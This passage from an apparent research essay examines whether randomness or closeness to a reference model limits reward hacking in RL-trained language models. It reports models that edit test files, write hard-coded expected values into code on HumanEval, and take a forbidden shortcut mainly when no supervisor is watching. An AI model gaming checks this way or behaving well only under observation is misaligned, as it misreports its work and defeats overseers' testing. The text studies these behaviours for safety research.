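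A fixed penalty is also hard to tune. Cohen and colleagues, who trained the silent teacher, first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised it enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything, so they switched to a fixed budget.

As a rough calculation for the Countdown task, suppose the starting model hacks in 1.2% of its responses and solves the problem honestly in 40%. A policy that always hacks is 4.4 nats away from it, while one that solves 78% honestly is only 0.3 nats away. If a hack always passes the test, hacking earns 0.22 more reward. The honest policy then scores higher after the penalty only if β is above about 0.05, and many developers who use a penalty set it lower. The threshold falls slowly as the hack becomes rarer in the starting model. If the model hacked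 in one response in 10,000, a policy that always hacks would be 9.2 nats away, and the threshold would still be about 0.025.

The choice of divergence also matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio between policy and reference model, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the heavy-tailed example described earlier, the KL penalty for cheating shrank to nothing, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 times the error size t, so the penalty grows as the cheating becomes more extreme.

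### What defenders of the argument can reply

Entropy falls less on prompts outside the training domain, so a model trained on mathematics may stay random elsewhere, which would support the moderation argument. But the studies measured the model's uncertainty about the text of the prompts themselves, which is an indirect guide to how varied its responses are. More importantly, exploitation can spread to prompts outside the training domain. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, after reinforcement learning on the Countdown task alone. They showed the models some of the test cases and counted how many of the solutions that passed these were cheats, such as code that returned the expected values.

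| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. A language model did the labelling, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. The study does not show whether these models' entropy on HumanEval was high or low, so randomness may have had some protective effect, though not enough to keep the rates from rising.

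Predictability might also make a model easier to test. If a model exploits a flaw in one response out of 1,000 to a given prompt, a tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the model does the same thing every time, one sample is enough. The evidence partly supports this. Hacks in the Countdown task were so uniform that comparing the files before and after would catch them. The silent teacher was also easy to notice: 96% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's conversations more complex or unpredictable than those of the 20-nat policy.

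But a deterministic model is predictable only on the prompts that testers try. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's games, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want it to avoid the shortcut regardless. The 14-billion-parameter model earned a visible reward of about 40, close to the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. It can seldom have been punished with so high a visible reward, so it must have taken the shortcut mainly when no supervisor was present. A test with a supervisor present would have shown good behaviour every time. The form of an exploit can also change between settings. Models that had learned to edit test files on the Countdown task wrote expected values into their code on HumanEval.

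The third reply is that some of the lost variety was wrong answers, as the Olmo 3 results show, and losing those is an improvement. This is true when the grader is reliable, but training removes whatever the grader marks down, and an unreliable grader can mark down honest work. In the Countdown task, true accuracy fell as hacking spread because some models stopped producing correct solutions they had been able to find.

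Even with a reliable grader, training can remove correct answers as well as errors. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with an automatic check and no penalty, and grouped the test problems by how often the model had solved that type before training. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in all four harder groups. The declines are small and come from one run, but they resemble the overtraining that Chen, Zheng and colleagues described.

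### The experiment that would decide it

None of these experiments varies entropy while holding the policy's distance from the reference model constant. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty each change both, and changing the temperature after training doesn't change the learned policy. The moderation argument depends on whether the more random of two policies exploits flaws less when both are equally far from a trusted model and earn the same proxy reward.

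The Countdown task would suit such a test, since its true reward can be calculated exactly with little compute. Researchers could give every run the same KL budget, as Cohen and colleagues did, and use a method such as Entrocraft to hold entropy at a collapsed level, at the starting level or above it. They would repeat this for several budgets, with at least five runs of each combination, because single runs of this kind vary a lot. They should also vary how often the starting model hacks, from one response in 100 to one in 100,000, since the argument depends on exploits being rare.

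If randomness itself moderates a policy, the hacking rate should fall as entropy rises within each KL budget. If closeness to a trusted model moderates it instead, the rate should depend on the budget and on how common the hack was at the start, and stay about the same across entropy levels. The experiments so far make the second outcome more likely, though two of the main ones used small models and single runs.
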